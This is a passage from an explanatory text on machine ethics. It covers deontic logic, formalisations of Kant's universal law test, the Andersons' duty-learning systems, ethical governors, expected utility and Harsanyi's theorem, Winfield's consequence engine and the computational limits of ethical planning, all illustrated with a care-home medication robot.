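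The problem remains if we write rules 2 and 3 in the same form. If we rewrite rule 3 as O(¬d → n), it follows from rule 1 alone, because she takes the dose in every ideal world and a conditional with a false first half counts as true. For the same reason, rule 1 would imply that if she refuses, the robot ought to set fire to the curtains. If we instead rewrite rule 2 as d → O(¬n), it follows from the fact that she refused alone. In English, none of the four sentences follows from the others, so neither translation is faithful.

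Rule 3 is a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, one that applies because something has not gone as it ought. Robots need many of these, since patients refuse, parts break and people ignore warnings. Later logics handle them by treating "ought, given that" as a basic notion. In *dyadic* deontic logic, O(n | ¬d) means that the robot ought to call a nurse given that the resident does not take the dose. To interpret it, we rank the possible situations:

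1. she takes the dose and the robot calls nobody;
2. she takes it and the robot calls a nurse anyway;
3. she refuses and the robot calls a nurse;
4. she refuses and the robot calls nobody.

O(n | ¬d) is true because the best situation in which she refuses the dose includes a call. O(¬n | d) is true because the best situation in which she takes it does not. There is no contradiction, because the unconditional O(n) does not follow from O(n | ¬d) and ¬d in this logic.

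Blocking that step leaves the robot without an actual instruction when she refuses. José Carmo and Andrew Jones therefore distinguished ideal obligations from actual ones, which depend on what is still possible. As long as she might still take the dose, the robot should aim for that. Once she has refused for good, only the last two situations remain possible, and the robot should call.

Other logics, called *non-monotonic*, let new information cancel a conclusion. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, favour them because ethical rules usually have exceptions. A programmer could tell the robot to call a nurse if the resident has refused a dose and nothing indicates that a doctor has excused it. If the robot then learns that a doctor has excused the dose, it can withdraw the conclusion that it should call a nurse without inconsistency.

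A consistent logic does not determine which rules a robot should follow. Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues tested candidate codes for two hospital robots in a theorem prover, a program that derives and checks proofs. One robot could end a patient's life support to obtain organs for five others, and the other could delay a patient's costly pain medication to save money. Both robots would act under the harshest utilitarian code, and neither would under the most benevolent code. The prover could establish what each code implied, but people had to judge the utilitarian code's implications repugnant. Dyoub and colleagues explain that the robots were meant to stop and ask a human if their reasoning failed.

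### Kant's universal law as a program

Kant's ethics attracts programmers because it seems to contain a procedure for finding duties, so nobody has to list them in advance. The first formulation of his *categorical imperative* is to act only on a maxim that you can at the same time will as a universal law. A maxim is a principle of the form "I will do this for that purpose". The test is whether you could act on the maxim without contradiction in a world where everyone did, not whether you would like everyone to act on it.

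In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, Powers (2006) considered three ways to mechanise the test but did not build any of them. A machine could check each maxim for consistency and classify it as forbidden, permitted or obligatory. It could add commonsense reasoning with exceptions, because whether a maxim defeats itself usually depends on everyday facts. Or it could check whether a new maxim coheres with those it already has, much as people revise their beliefs when a new one doesn't fit.

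Others have since written working versions. In *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, Lindner and Bentzen (2018) modelled Kant's rule against using people merely as means in terms of causes and effects. In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) expressed the categorical imperative in dyadic deontic logic and ran it in the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL, which lets people inspect the reasoning behind each verdict. Olson's *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) presents the Formula of the Universal Law Logic (FULL), which gives the clearest account of where the contradiction comes from.

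Philosophers disagree about the kind of contradiction Kant had in mind. Olson follows Christine Korsgaard and Onora O'Neill, for whom a maxim fails if the action would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone acted on the maxim. FULL has four main expressions:

- Does(a, b): agent *a* performs action *b*;
- Causes(φ, ψ): doing φ brings about ψ;
- Wills(a, φ): *a* is committed to making φ true;
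- For(φ, ψ): the maxim "I will do φ in order to achieve ψ".

The rules describe a rational agent. An agent who wills something does not will its opposite, and also wills whatever it entails. An agent must be alive to will anything. An agent who acts on a maxim believes the action is a cause of the maxim's purpose.

Olson's first case is Karli, who wants money to travel and considers borrowing it from her friend Jan with a false promise to repay. Her maxim M is

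For(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli))

To universalise it, FULL replaces the names with variables. The result, UL(M), is that everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to somebody:

∀a₁ [ Wills(a₁, HasTravelMoney(a₁)) → ∃a₂ Does(a₁, falsePromise(a₂)) ]

M is permissible if and only if no contradiction follows from the background facts together with Wills(karli, UL(M)) and Wills(karli, M). The proof that it is impermissible runs as follows:

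1. Karli wills the universal law. At least one other person wants travel money, so in the world she wills, somebody makes a false promise.
2. People believe promises to repay only if nobody breaks them. Karli therefore wills a world in which nobody believes such promises.
3. A promise brings in money only if the other person believes it. So Karli wills that her promise does *not* cause her to have the money.
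4. She also wills to act on her maxim, and so wills that her promise *does* cause her to have it.
5. Nobody can will both, so the maxim is impermissible.

The proof against murdering a rival for a job works the same way. Murder secures the job only if nobody murders you, and in the universalised world another candidate who wants the job will murder you. A third maxim, to help nobody in order to have more leisure, fails differently. Everybody wants leisure, so in the universalised world nobody helps anyone. No one can stay alive without some help, so Karli wills a world in which she is dead, although she has to be alive to will anything. Kantians derive a *perfect* duty (never do this) from the first two cases and an *imperfect* duty (help some people, sometimes) from the third.

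Because a maxim includes a purpose, FULL can distinguish Karli with a knife from a surgeon who cuts into a willing patient. The surgeon's maxim passes because surgery still saves lives if every surgeon performs it. A simple rule against cutting people would need an exception for surgery.

We can apply the test to the care robot when it considers hiding the pill in the resident's pudding so that she takes her medicine. If every carer did this, residents would become suspicious of their pudding and the trick would stop working, so the maxim fails. But a resident with severe dementia might never suspect anything, so the trick would still work even if every carer used it. The maxim would then pass, although many people would think it worse to deceive someone so defenceless. The test's verdict depends on whether people find out, which doesn't seem to be what makes the deception wrong.

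Olson's proofs also assume very strong background facts. If people believe promises to repay only when nobody breaks one, a single liar anywhere has already ended borrowing. FULL would then forbid honest promises to repay too, because they would not bring in money. Olson recognises that promising survives occasional lies and plans to add expressions such as "few" and "most". Even with that change, FULL would still forbid some harmless maxims. Suppose a delivery robot takes the lift early to avoid the queue. Going early works only if the others who dislike queues don't do the same, so the proof against the murderer's maxim in FULL also applies to the robot's.

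FULL's definition of obligation causes another problem. It makes an action obligatory for a purpose if *omitting* it for that purpose is impermissible. Merely refraining from lying to Jan does not produce any money. If we add that fact as a premise, the maxim "I will not lie to Jan, in order to get travel money" is impermissible simply because it is ineffective. The definition then makes Karli's lie obligatory, although the earlier proof made it impermissible, which is the kind of conflict that Chisholm found.

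Olson adds that the test is limited because somebody must first describe the action. If Karli's maxim is to "destroy a collection of cells", which accurately describes murder, it may pass the test. Choosing the right description probably takes moral judgment, which the logic was supposed to reduce the need for.

### May a Kantian build a Kantian machine?

In 2009 the philosopher Ryan Tonkens raised a different objection, that building a Kantian machine would violate Kant's own ethics. For Kant, a moral agent must be rational and free, and so able to act wrongly. A machine whose program fixes everything it does is therefore not a Kantian agent. If engineers did make a free machine, they would have made it to serve human purposes, and Tonkens argues that this treats it merely as a means, which Kant forbids. The machine would also have dignity and a claim to rights like ours, which Tonkens assumes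 machine ethicists do not want to grant.

A Kantian could reply that Kant's rule forbids treating people *merely* as means. Parents may have a child partly to help on the farm, and they do no wrong if they also respect the child as a person. The reply is weaker for a company that means to sell its robots and switch them off. White, in *Autonomous Reboot*, argues that Kant's ethics requires us to create fully autonomous moral machines and to grant them rights. Benossi and Bernecker, in *A Kantian Perspective on Robot Ethics*, hold that it is permissible to keep robots from becoming moral persons because the intention behind doing so fits respect for human life and its rational nature.

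The easiest solution is to stop trying to build a genuine moral agent. Powers later proposed what he called limited behaviourism, which judges a machine only by whether its acts are right. A robot could then check its plans with the universal law test without being free or having any claim on us. *What Can A Robot Teach Us about Kantian Ethics?* reaches a similar position from the premise that a genuine moral agent must be able to act immorally. It argues that we can't morally want robots with that ability, only robots that simulate moral behaviour. This answers Tonkens, but it abandons Kant's view that an act has moral worth only if the agent does it from duty.

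### Prima facie duties and the Andersons' systems

Kant thought that a perfect duty such as truthfulness has no exceptions. The British philosopher W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), proposed that duties are only *prima facie*, meaning that each one holds unless a weightier duty overrides it in the situation. His list included keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, gratitude, justice, helping others, improving oneself and not causing harm. Ross gave no formula for deciding which duty is weightier, because he thought people have to use their judgment, which can be wrong.

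Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, set out to learn the missing formula from examples. In *Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson 2007), they call the field inherently interdisciplinary, and their own systems needed both professions. After Jeremy, a program based on utilitarianism, they built W.D., named after Ross. They then built MedEthEx, the medical adviser from the antibiotic example, and EthEl, which reminds elderly people to take their medicine. GenEth is a tool for extracting principles in any domain.

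These systems score an action on each duty with an integer that shows how far the action satisfies or violates that duty. In the care home, for example, one patient might refuse a blood thinner and another a vitamin. In each case the robot can call the nurse or accept the refusal. The scores in this example are invented and range from −2 (serious violation) to +2 (full satisfaction).

| Duty | Blood thinner: call / accept | Difference | Vitamin: call / accept | Difference |
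|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent harm | +1 / −1 | +2 | 0 / 0 | 0 |
| Do good | +1 / −1 | +2 | +1 / −1 | +2 |
| Respect autonomy | −1 / +1 | −2 | −1 / +1 | −2 |

Suppose ethicists agree that the robot should call about the blood thinner and accept the refusal of the vitamin. The learning method, *inductive logic programming*, looks for if–then rules that fit all the verdicts. It can begin with the most general rule, that calling is always preferable. This rule gives the wrong verdict on the vitamin, so the program adds the weakest condition that excludes that case. Calling is then preferable if the difference on harm is at least 1.

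Now the ethicists consider a resident who has signed an agreement that nobody may disturb her at night. The difference on harm is again +2, but on autonomy it is −4, and they say that the robot should accept her refusal. The program adds a second condition, and the rule becomes:

call supersedes accept if Δharm ≥ 1 and Δautonomy ≥ −3

where Δ is the score for calling minus the score for accepting. The robot can apply this to a case that no one has judged. If another resident refuses an antibiotic and the differences are +1 on harm, +1 on good and −2 on autonomy, both conditions hold and the robot calls the nurse.

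Dyoub and colleagues also describe a weighted sum of duties in MedEthEx and EthEl. With equal weights, the blood thinner's differences add up to +2, which favours calling, but the vitamin's add up to 0, a tie. The learned rule gives a definite answer in both cases. Under that rule, a difference of −4 on autonomy always blocks the call, however much good calling would do.

A few examples were enough to produce the rule, and a nurse could read and object to it. But someone still has to choose the scores and put a disturbed night and an unwanted reminder on the same scale.

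In 2010 the Andersons described in *Scientific American* how they had programmed a principle of this kind into Nao, a small humanoid robot. A doctor enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could cause and how many hours that harm would take to develop, with similar figures for the benefit. After a refusal, the scores change over time until, under the principle, the robot should give another reminder or message the doctor. The robot therefore accepts a refusal for longer if the medicine matters less.

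In a test of GenEth reported in 2014, the Andersons gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains, including medication reminders, and compared their answers with those derived from the system's learned principles. Of the ethicists' 140 answers, 123 (about 88 per cent) matched the system's. This is encouraging for such simple rules, but some of the questions had also served as training cases, and the Andersons deliberately train on cases where ethicists agree. We can therefore learn little from the result about cases that divide the experts, or about whether a robot in a real home would score the situation correctly.

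### The ethical governor

The Andersons' principles help a robot choose among its actions. An *ethical governor* is a separate component that checks an action the robot has already chosen and can block it. Ronald Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech designed the original for armed military robots. It compared each proposed use of force with constraints from international humanitarian law, and the robot could fire only if the governor allowed it.

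Shim and Arkin (2017), in *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, adapted the idea to people with Parkinson's disease. The disease can stiffen the muscles of the face, so a patient may look blank while feeling ashamed or upset, and a caregiver may misread them. The robot sits in on their sessions and steps in when someone's dignity is at risk. Unlike the military governor, it watches what people do, not what the robot is about to do, and it has to produce an action as well as a yes or no. It has six rules, which Shim and Arkin drew from clinical manuals:

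| Rule | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No yelling | Patient's voice stays well above its own average | Suggests calming down |
| No foul language | Patient uses more than a set number of offensive words | Suggests calming down |
| No interrupting | Patient talks over the caregiver, except for "uh-huh" and the like | Suggests calming down |
| No withdrawal | Patient is silent for a set time | Invites the patient to talk, or makes a joke |
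| Stay in the session | Seat sensor finds the chair empty for a set time | Asks the patient to come back |
| Keep everyone safe | Patient or caregiver is in a listed risk situation | Asks them to stop |

When several rules apply, the robot follows a priority order set by an expert, with safety at the top. If two rules have equal priority, it picks one at random. It also records which interventions have failed in the session and stops using them.

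An occupational therapy expert who reviewed the rules insisted that safety come first and warned that the robot's remarks must not blame patients. Yet the first five rules concern only the patient's behaviour. A caregiver who shouts at the patient triggers none of them, which is odd in a system that is supposed to protect the dignity of both. The silence rule is also risky because Parkinson's often weakens the voice, so the robot could mistake a symptom for reluctance. Similarly, a competent adult may leave a session simply because they no longer want to continue.

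Shim and Arkin planned to evaluate the system with focus groups of patients and caregivers, and eventually in a clinic. According to the project's page, *Intervening Ethical Governor*, the researchers later put the governor on a humanoid robot, recorded simulated sessions and interviewed people aged 60 or older about the videos. Such interviews can show whether viewers find an intervention appropriate, but not whether it improves relations between patients and caregivers.

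A recent governor for robot arms replaces the handwritten rules with a language model. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, trained a small model on short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable acts. Given a description of the robot's next task, it estimates the probability p that the task is unsafe. The governor then calculates a risk score:

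R = 0.6p + 0.2U + 0.2V

U is the model's uncertainty (1 minus the probability of the more likely answer), and V is the variance of the two probabilities. The arm carries out the task if R is below a set threshold and otherwise moves to a safe position.

With only two possible answers, the extra terms U and V depend entirely on p, and with these weights R always rises when p rises. A probability of 0.5 gives a score of 0.4, and a probability of 0.9 gives about 0.6. Any threshold for R therefore blocks exactly the same tasks as some threshold for p.

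On descriptions it had not seen in training, the model correctly passed 1,173 acceptable acts and caught 866 unacceptable ones. It raised 324 false alarms and missed 419 unacceptable acts. Its accuracy was about 73 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for calling everything acceptable. The misses, which matter most in a safety filter, were about a third of all the unacceptable acts. During training, the model's error on new descriptions, measured by its loss, roughly tripled from 0.55 to 1.75 while its error on the training examples fell, a sign that it was memorising them.

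Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut ran the arm only in simulation, where they report that tasks with potential physical harm consistently got high scores. But a governor that relies on descriptions can't detect a hand that the description leaves out. The safe position is also safe only for some robots. An arm that stops moving is unlikely to hurt anyone, but a care robot that stops after a resident has refused her insulin won't remind her again or call a nurse.

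## Consequences and expected utility

Consequentialism requires a robot to compare doing nothing with its other options, because doing nothing also has outcomes and is not automatically safe. In the medication case, where serious harm has a utility of −100, the expected utility is −5 for accepting the resident's refusal, −3 for reminding her and −4.5 for notifying a nurse, so the robot reminds her.

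This verdict depends on how bad the harm is. If we write its value as −h and keep the table's other figures, the three expected utilities are:

- accept the refusal: −0.05h
- remind her again: −0.02h − 1
- notify a nurse: −0.005h − 4

Accepting is best if h is below about 33, reminding if h is between 33 and 200, and notifying if h is above 200. For a vitamin with h = 20, the totals for accepting, reminding and notifying are −1, −1.4 and −4.1, so the robot accepts. For insulin with h = 300, they are −15, −7 and −5.5, so it notifies the nurse. The designer doesn't need an exact figure for h, since two nurses who put it at 60 and at 150 would both want the robot to remind her.

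The value of h depends on whose judgment it represents. If the resident knows the probabilities and would still rather be left alone than reminded, then she considers serious harm less than 33 times as bad as a reminder. The −100 in the table therefore can't represent her preferences, so it must be somebody else's judgment of how much her health matters. People use the word "utility" for both a person's preferences and this kind of judgment, although they are different things.

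### What von Neumann and Morgenstern measured

In decision theory, utilities represent one agent's preferences between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains how to find them. Suppose a resident likes a visit from her daughter best, a film second and an evening alone least. We give the visit a utility of 1 and the evening alone a utility of 0. We offer her a choice between the film for certain and a gamble that gives her the visit with probability p and the evening alone otherwise. If she is indifferent when p is 0.75, the film has a utility of 0.75.

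Her preferences fit such numbers exactly when they meet the four conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem:

- **Completeness:** she can compare any two options, even if only to say that she is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
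- **Independence:** if she likes B at least as much as A, she still does when each is the prize in a gamble with the same probability of winning and the same consolation prize.

A simple defence of transitivity is that someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will pay a little for each swap and end up with what she had at the start, but less money. Independence is more controversial because of a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. In a version with 100 lottery tickets, people first choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. They then choose between a gamble in which 34 tickets pay $2,400 and one in which 33 pay $2,500. The remaining tickets in both of these gambles pay nothing.

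Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the $2,500 gamble in the second. If we set the utility of nothing at 0, the first choice means that

u(2400) > 0.33 · u(2500) + 0.66 · u(2400)

and so 0.34 · u(2400) > 0.33 · u(2500). The second choice means the exact opposite. No utilities fit both, so a robot that maximises expected utility can't reproduce these people's attitude to risk, whatever numbers its designer gives it. Some theorists conclude that the people are making a mistake. Others, such as the philosopher Lara Buchak, think it can be rational to give the worst outcomes extra weight. A care-home resident might well feel that certainty has a value of its own, and her robot would then need a different rule of choice.

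### From one person's gambles to everyone's good

None of these conditions gives an agent a reason to care about anyone else. Utilitarians claim that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of well-being, but Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that the early utilitarians gave little argument for adding. Jeremy Bentham simply told his readers to add it up. By the middle of the twentieth century, many economists had given up on the sum, and Abram Bergson had recommended that each person choose a formula for social welfare based on their own values. John Harsanyi (1955) argued in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* that the choice is much narrower.

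His *aggregation theorem* concerns a fixed group of people and all the gambles over a finite set of outcomes. We rank the gambles by how good they are for each person, and also by how good they are overall. Greaves states three conditions:

1. The overall ranking meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
2. Each person's ranking meets them too.
3. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for somebody, it is better overall.

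It follows that we can choose a utility scale uᵢ for each person *i* so that the overall value of any gamble *p* is

EU(p) = Σᵢ Σₓ p(x) · uᵢ(x)

where p(x) is the probability of outcome *x*. In words, overall value is the sum of everyone's expected utilities.

The formula has to add people's utilities. Multiplying them, for example, would break the third condition. Suppose Ann and Ben both want the physiotherapist's only free hour. Whoever gets it has a utility of 4, and the other has 0. The product is 0 either way, so a coin toss for the hour also has an overall value of 0. But the toss gives each of them an expected utility of 2. If half an hour is also worth 2 to each, the toss is exactly as good for each of them as splitting the hour. Multiplication still ranks splitting above the toss, because splitting has a product of 4. Addition gives 4 for all of these options.

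In this example, adding utilities ranks the toss no higher than giving Ann the hour, although the toss seems fairer. The American economist Peter Diamond made this objection in 1967 and concluded that the overall ranking need not satisfy independence. Someone who values equality for its own sake may instead reject the third condition. They could prefer splitting the hour, even though Ann and Ben are both indifferent between the split and the toss, because the toss always leaves one of them with nothing.

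In Harsanyi's second argument, an impartial observer chooses between societies, with an equal chance of becoming any member of the chosen one. An observer who follows expected utility theory will again compare sums of utility. Rawls reached a different result from a similar thought experiment, because he thought people who did not know their place in society would protect whoever was worst off.

The theorem doesn't determine how to scale each person's utilities. If we multiply all Ben's utilities by ten, they represent his preferences equally well, but his preferences now dominate the sum. Two people with identical preferences may also differ in how much is at stake for them. One may find the favourite option a dream come true while the other finds it the best of a bad lot, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. For this reason Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen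 debate on utilitarianism*, describes Harsanyi's results as axiomatisations of "weighted utilitarian" rules. The weights have to come from a comparison between people.

Many economists reject comparisons of utility between people. Ng defends them in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, using an idea from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, who took the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice as a common unit. Whether or not that unit works, designers can't avoid the problem by leaving the comparison out, because a robot that sends the only nurse on duty to Ann instead of Ben has in effect given Ann's need priority over Ben's.

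### Do these utilities measure well-being?

Suppose we could measure Ann's and Ben's well-being directly, and that each is cautious about risking it. They rank gambles by the expected square root of their well-being, so the square root is their von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. One policy gives Ann a well-being of 100 and Ben 0, while another gives them 36 each. The first produces more total well-being, 100 against 72. But with equal weights, the utilities sum to √100 + √0 = 10 under the first policy and √36 + √36 = 12 under the second, so the second ranks higher under Harsanyi's formula.

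The economist Amartya Sen and, later, Weymark objected that Harsanyi had not defended utilitarianism, because his theorem adds up numbers that represent choices between gambles. The axioms don't guarantee that equal differences in those numbers represent equal differences in well-being. If they don't, the formula may give extra weight to people who are badly off, which prioritarians want and utilitarians reject.

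Sen said that his figures for welfare came from introspection about how well off people are, and that he had no obligation to derive them from gambles. Harsanyi replied that if we agree to choose policies by a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, refusing to call them welfare only disguises our utilitarianism. Greaves thinks Harsanyi missed Sen's point but was still right. She compares welfare to the size of cube-shaped packages. Everyone can agree which of two packages is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side, twice the area of a face or twice the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't determine which. If earlier talk of well-being settled only which lives are better than others, there was no fact about how much better they are for Harsanyi to get wrong. He could choose a scale, much as physicists chose a definition of "mass" after relativity showed that the old notion covered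 two different quantities. Greaves tentatively concludes that the earlier talk was indeterminate in this way.

This is a good defence of Harsanyi's use of the word "utilitarianism", but a robot's designer still has to choose a scale. The designer could ask residents to choose between gambles or to rate their evenings from 0 to 10. If the residents are as cautious as Ann and Ben, the two methods will produce robots that act differently. Greaves's argument doesn't give the designer a reason to prefer one of them.

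### Jeremy, Utilibot and the problem of a single scale

The first utilitarian machines used neither method. The Andersons' program Jeremy, from the mid-2000s, relied on its user's rough estimates of pleasure. CogSci Summaries quotes the formula from their 2007 article:

total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

The sum includes everyone affected, and the right action is the one with the highest total. Suppose a robot could play a resident's favourite records for an hour at midnight. If her pleasure has an intensity of 2 and a probability of 0.9, she contributes 2 × 60 × 0.9 = 108. Her neighbour has a 0.5 chance of waking up and suffering with an intensity of −3, which contributes −90. The total is +18, so the robot plays the music. If a second neighbour would be affected in the same way, the total is −72 and the robot doesn't play it.

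Jeremy's formula counts only pleasure and displeasure, so a robot's flattery might score well even if the resident would hate to learn that it was insincere. Preference utilitarians instead count the satisfaction of her preferences, including her wish for honesty. As the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* points out, they must then decide whose preferences count and how to compare their strength. If a resident has dementia, they must also choose between her current wishes and those she wrote down five years ago.

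According to Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, the Andersons' later, duty-based systems used a method inspired by Rawls's reflective equilibrium to learn a principle from cases.

Utilibot, a more ambitious design from the same period, was a household robot that Cloos proposed in *The Utilibot Project*. It would make decisions by maximising human well-being. It would estimate the state of the people and the home using Bayesian networks, diagrams of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. A Markov decision process would then supply the actions and their values. To solve this process, the robot would start with any policy, calculate its value, switch to a better action wherever there was one, and repeat until nothing improved.

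A robot that maximizes expected utility needs one number for every outcome. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) objects that there is no clear or agreed method for finding it. If an injury counts as −10 and a death as −100, ten injuries are as bad as one death, which the paper says doesn't match intuition. Changing the value of a death to −1,000 only means that it takes a hundred injuries to be as bad as one death.

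A designer could give up the exchange rate and treat any death as worse than any number of injuries. This violates continuity, and the robot would then let a hundred people break their hips to reduce one person's risk of dying by a billionth. Most of us, however, seem to accept some exchange rate when the risks are small. Many people say they would never risk their life for $10, but they would cross a street to pick up a $10 note.

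Adding up harms to different people needs its own justification. In an example that Kolker and colleagues take from earlier work, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. Each death counts as −10. If he steals it, there is a 0.15 chance that only he dies, a 0.15 chance that only she dies and a 0.1 chance that both die, so the expected utility is −1.5 − 1.5 − 2 = −5. If he waits two hours for his next delivery, he has a 0.6 chance of dying in each hour, which gives a total chance of 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 and an expected utility of −8.4. Stealing therefore has the higher expected utility, although it gives Carla, who would otherwise be in no danger, a one in four chance of dying. In the sum, her risk counts the same as an equal extra risk to Hal. Changing the value of a death will not reverse the result, so anyone who thinks Hal has no right to impose this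 risk on Carla needs a constraint on maximising expected utility.

### Winfield's consequence engine

The British roboticist Alan Winfield thought consequences were a good place to begin with a real robot because it can estimate them in a simulation. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, he writes that it is much harder to think how to build a robot with duty-based or virtue ethics. Tolmeijer and colleagues found more machines that use duties, but this does not contradict Winfield's view. A program can easily apply a rule when a person has already described the situation in words, whereas a small wheeled robot can predict a collision far more easily than it can recognise a broken promise.

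Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave a robot a simulator of itself and its surroundings, which they called a consequence engine. Before the robot moves, the engine simulates what each possible next action would do to the robot and to anyone nearby, and rates the danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). In their example, a person is walking towards a hole.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Result |
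|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Only the person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Only the person falls in |

If every action is equally safe for the person, the robot picks one that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action least dangerous for the person, so here it goes right and blocks the way. This rule is based on consequences, but it doesn't maximise expected utility, because it uses no probabilities and puts the person's safety before the robot's instead of adding the two. If the collision were rated 6 for both, a robot that minimised the total danger would stand still, for a total of 10 instead of 12, while a robot following Winfield's rule would still choose the collision.

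The team tested the idea with e-pucks, small two-wheeled robots, in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres with a virtual "hole". The rescuer, A, received every robot's position from a tracking system. Twice a second, a laptop simulated about 30 possible moves for A, each ten seconds into the future. Another e-puck, H, stood in for the person. H could not detect the hole, but it swerved when something came close, so A could save it by getting in its way.

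On its own, A always avoided the hole. When H headed for the hole, A left its route, intercepted H and then continued to its goal. It succeeded every time, though the team doesn't give the number of runs. The team then added a second stand-in, H2, at the same distance from the hole, and did 33 runs. A saved at least one of the two in about 58 per cent of them, including the 9 per cent in which it saved both. It saved neither in the other 14 or so.

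Winfield (2014), in *On internal models part 2 ethical robot*, described one of these failures as "really great dithering". H and H2 were in equal danger, so the engine prioritised neither, and A tried to reach both at once until it was too late, like the robot in "Runaround" that circles the pool. The engine also started afresh every half-second, and nothing committed A to a rescue it had begun. When A did succeed, it was because of noise in the robots' starting places and times, which sometimes led the engine to detect one danger first and send A to that robot.

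Winfield and colleagues call this a dilemma. They deliberately added no rule for choosing between H and H2 because they thought such a rule should have an ethical basis. For a consequentialist, however, the case is easy. Saving either robot is better than saving neither, so A should pick one and keep going. A failed because it compared single moves instead of whole plans. A coin toss at the start would have fixed this and given H and H2 an equal chance of being saved, the kind of fairness Diamond cared about.

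The experiment showed that a cheap robot can predict and prevent a simple accident in real time. A person would be harder to model than H, which A assumed would keep going in a straight line. The team did not claim that the robot was ethical in a sense a philosopher would accept.

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) developed the approach in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, which again relies on internal simulation instead of checking statements in a logic. They knew of only two earlier projects that had given real robots moral principles, the Andersons' and Winfield's own. They also showed that someone could easily make such a robot harmful by reversing its code. Kolker and colleagues report that most work on ethical planning still either maximises expected utility, as the method behind Utilibot does, or assumes that each action has one certain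 outcome.

### How much a robot can compute

Even if everyone agreed on the values, the robot would still have to find the best plan. Suppose it can choose one or more of 30 activities for a resident's week, and the value of each depends on which others it chooses. A walk, for example, may be pleasant alone but exhausting after physiotherapy. There are 2³⁰ − 1 combinations, or just over a billion, and checking them all at one per second would take 34 years. A computer that checked a billion per second would need 13 days for 50 activities and about 37 years for 60.

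*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) is the source of these sums. It uses salad ingredients as the example and gives the last figure as 37 billion years, apparently by mistake. Computer scientists call a problem *tractable* if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, such as n² or n³. Each added activity doubles the number of steps needed to check every combination. For many problems of this kind, nobody knows a method that is always fast, and most experts believe none exists, though they haven't proved it.

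Stenseke finds such problems throughout normative ethics. For consequentialism, they arise when a robot plans a series of actions, works out what causes what, or acts when it can't observe everything that matters. Approaches based on duties or virtues face them too, because reasoning with general rules and learning from examples also become intractable. Some of the problems are even *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible".

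Intractability concerns the worst case and usually the exact best answer. It rules out a guarantee that the robot will always find the best act in reasonable time, however complicated its situation. The robot can still compare the three acts in the medication table. Intractability is also no reason to prefer a human carer, because people don't compare a billion plans either.

A consequentialist can accept this by separating the standard for a right act from the method for choosing one. The best act is still the one with the best expected outcome, even if the robot has to look for it with a shortcut. Some shortcuts have a known maximum error. In an MDP with γ = 0.9 and rewards between −10 and 10, everything after the first 50 steps can change a policy's value by at most

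0.9⁵⁰ × 10 / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 0.5

Ignoring those later steps therefore can't reverse the order of two policies whose values differ by more than about 1.

Estimating probabilities by simulation is riskier, because a small number of runs can miss a rare disaster. In the medication case, notifying the nurse leaves a 0.005 chance of serious harm. If the robot simulates that act 100 times, there is a 61 per cent chance that the harm never occurs in any run, and the robot would then estimate its probability as zero. After 100 runs, the estimated expected utility of reminding the resident is typically off by about 1.4 units, almost as much as the 1.5-unit gap between reminding and notifying. With 10,000 runs the error falls to 0.14, but at the speed of Winfield's engine that many runs would take nearly three minutes for each act.

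Another shortcut is to do the calculations in advance and give the robot a rule. Kuipers (2016) describes rules and constraints as heuristics that can evaluate a situation fast enough for real-time decisions, and notes that they resemble deontology. A consequentialist designer could therefore program the robot to call a nurse whenever a resident refuses insulin. If the rule has a bad result, this designer will accept it as a drawback of deciding quickly and may look for a better rule. A deontologist who had chosen the same rule might still think the robot did the right thing.

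## Whether duties can be expressed in a decision model

A consequentialist and a deontologist can both program a robot to call a nurse whenever a resident refuses insulin. If each could reproduce the behaviour the other programs in every case, designers would need only one kind of decision model, in which the robot maximises value and keeping a duty has value. This would suit most planning software, which already maximises a reward. The dispute between the two theories would then make no difference to what a robot does.

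### Duties as part of the outcome

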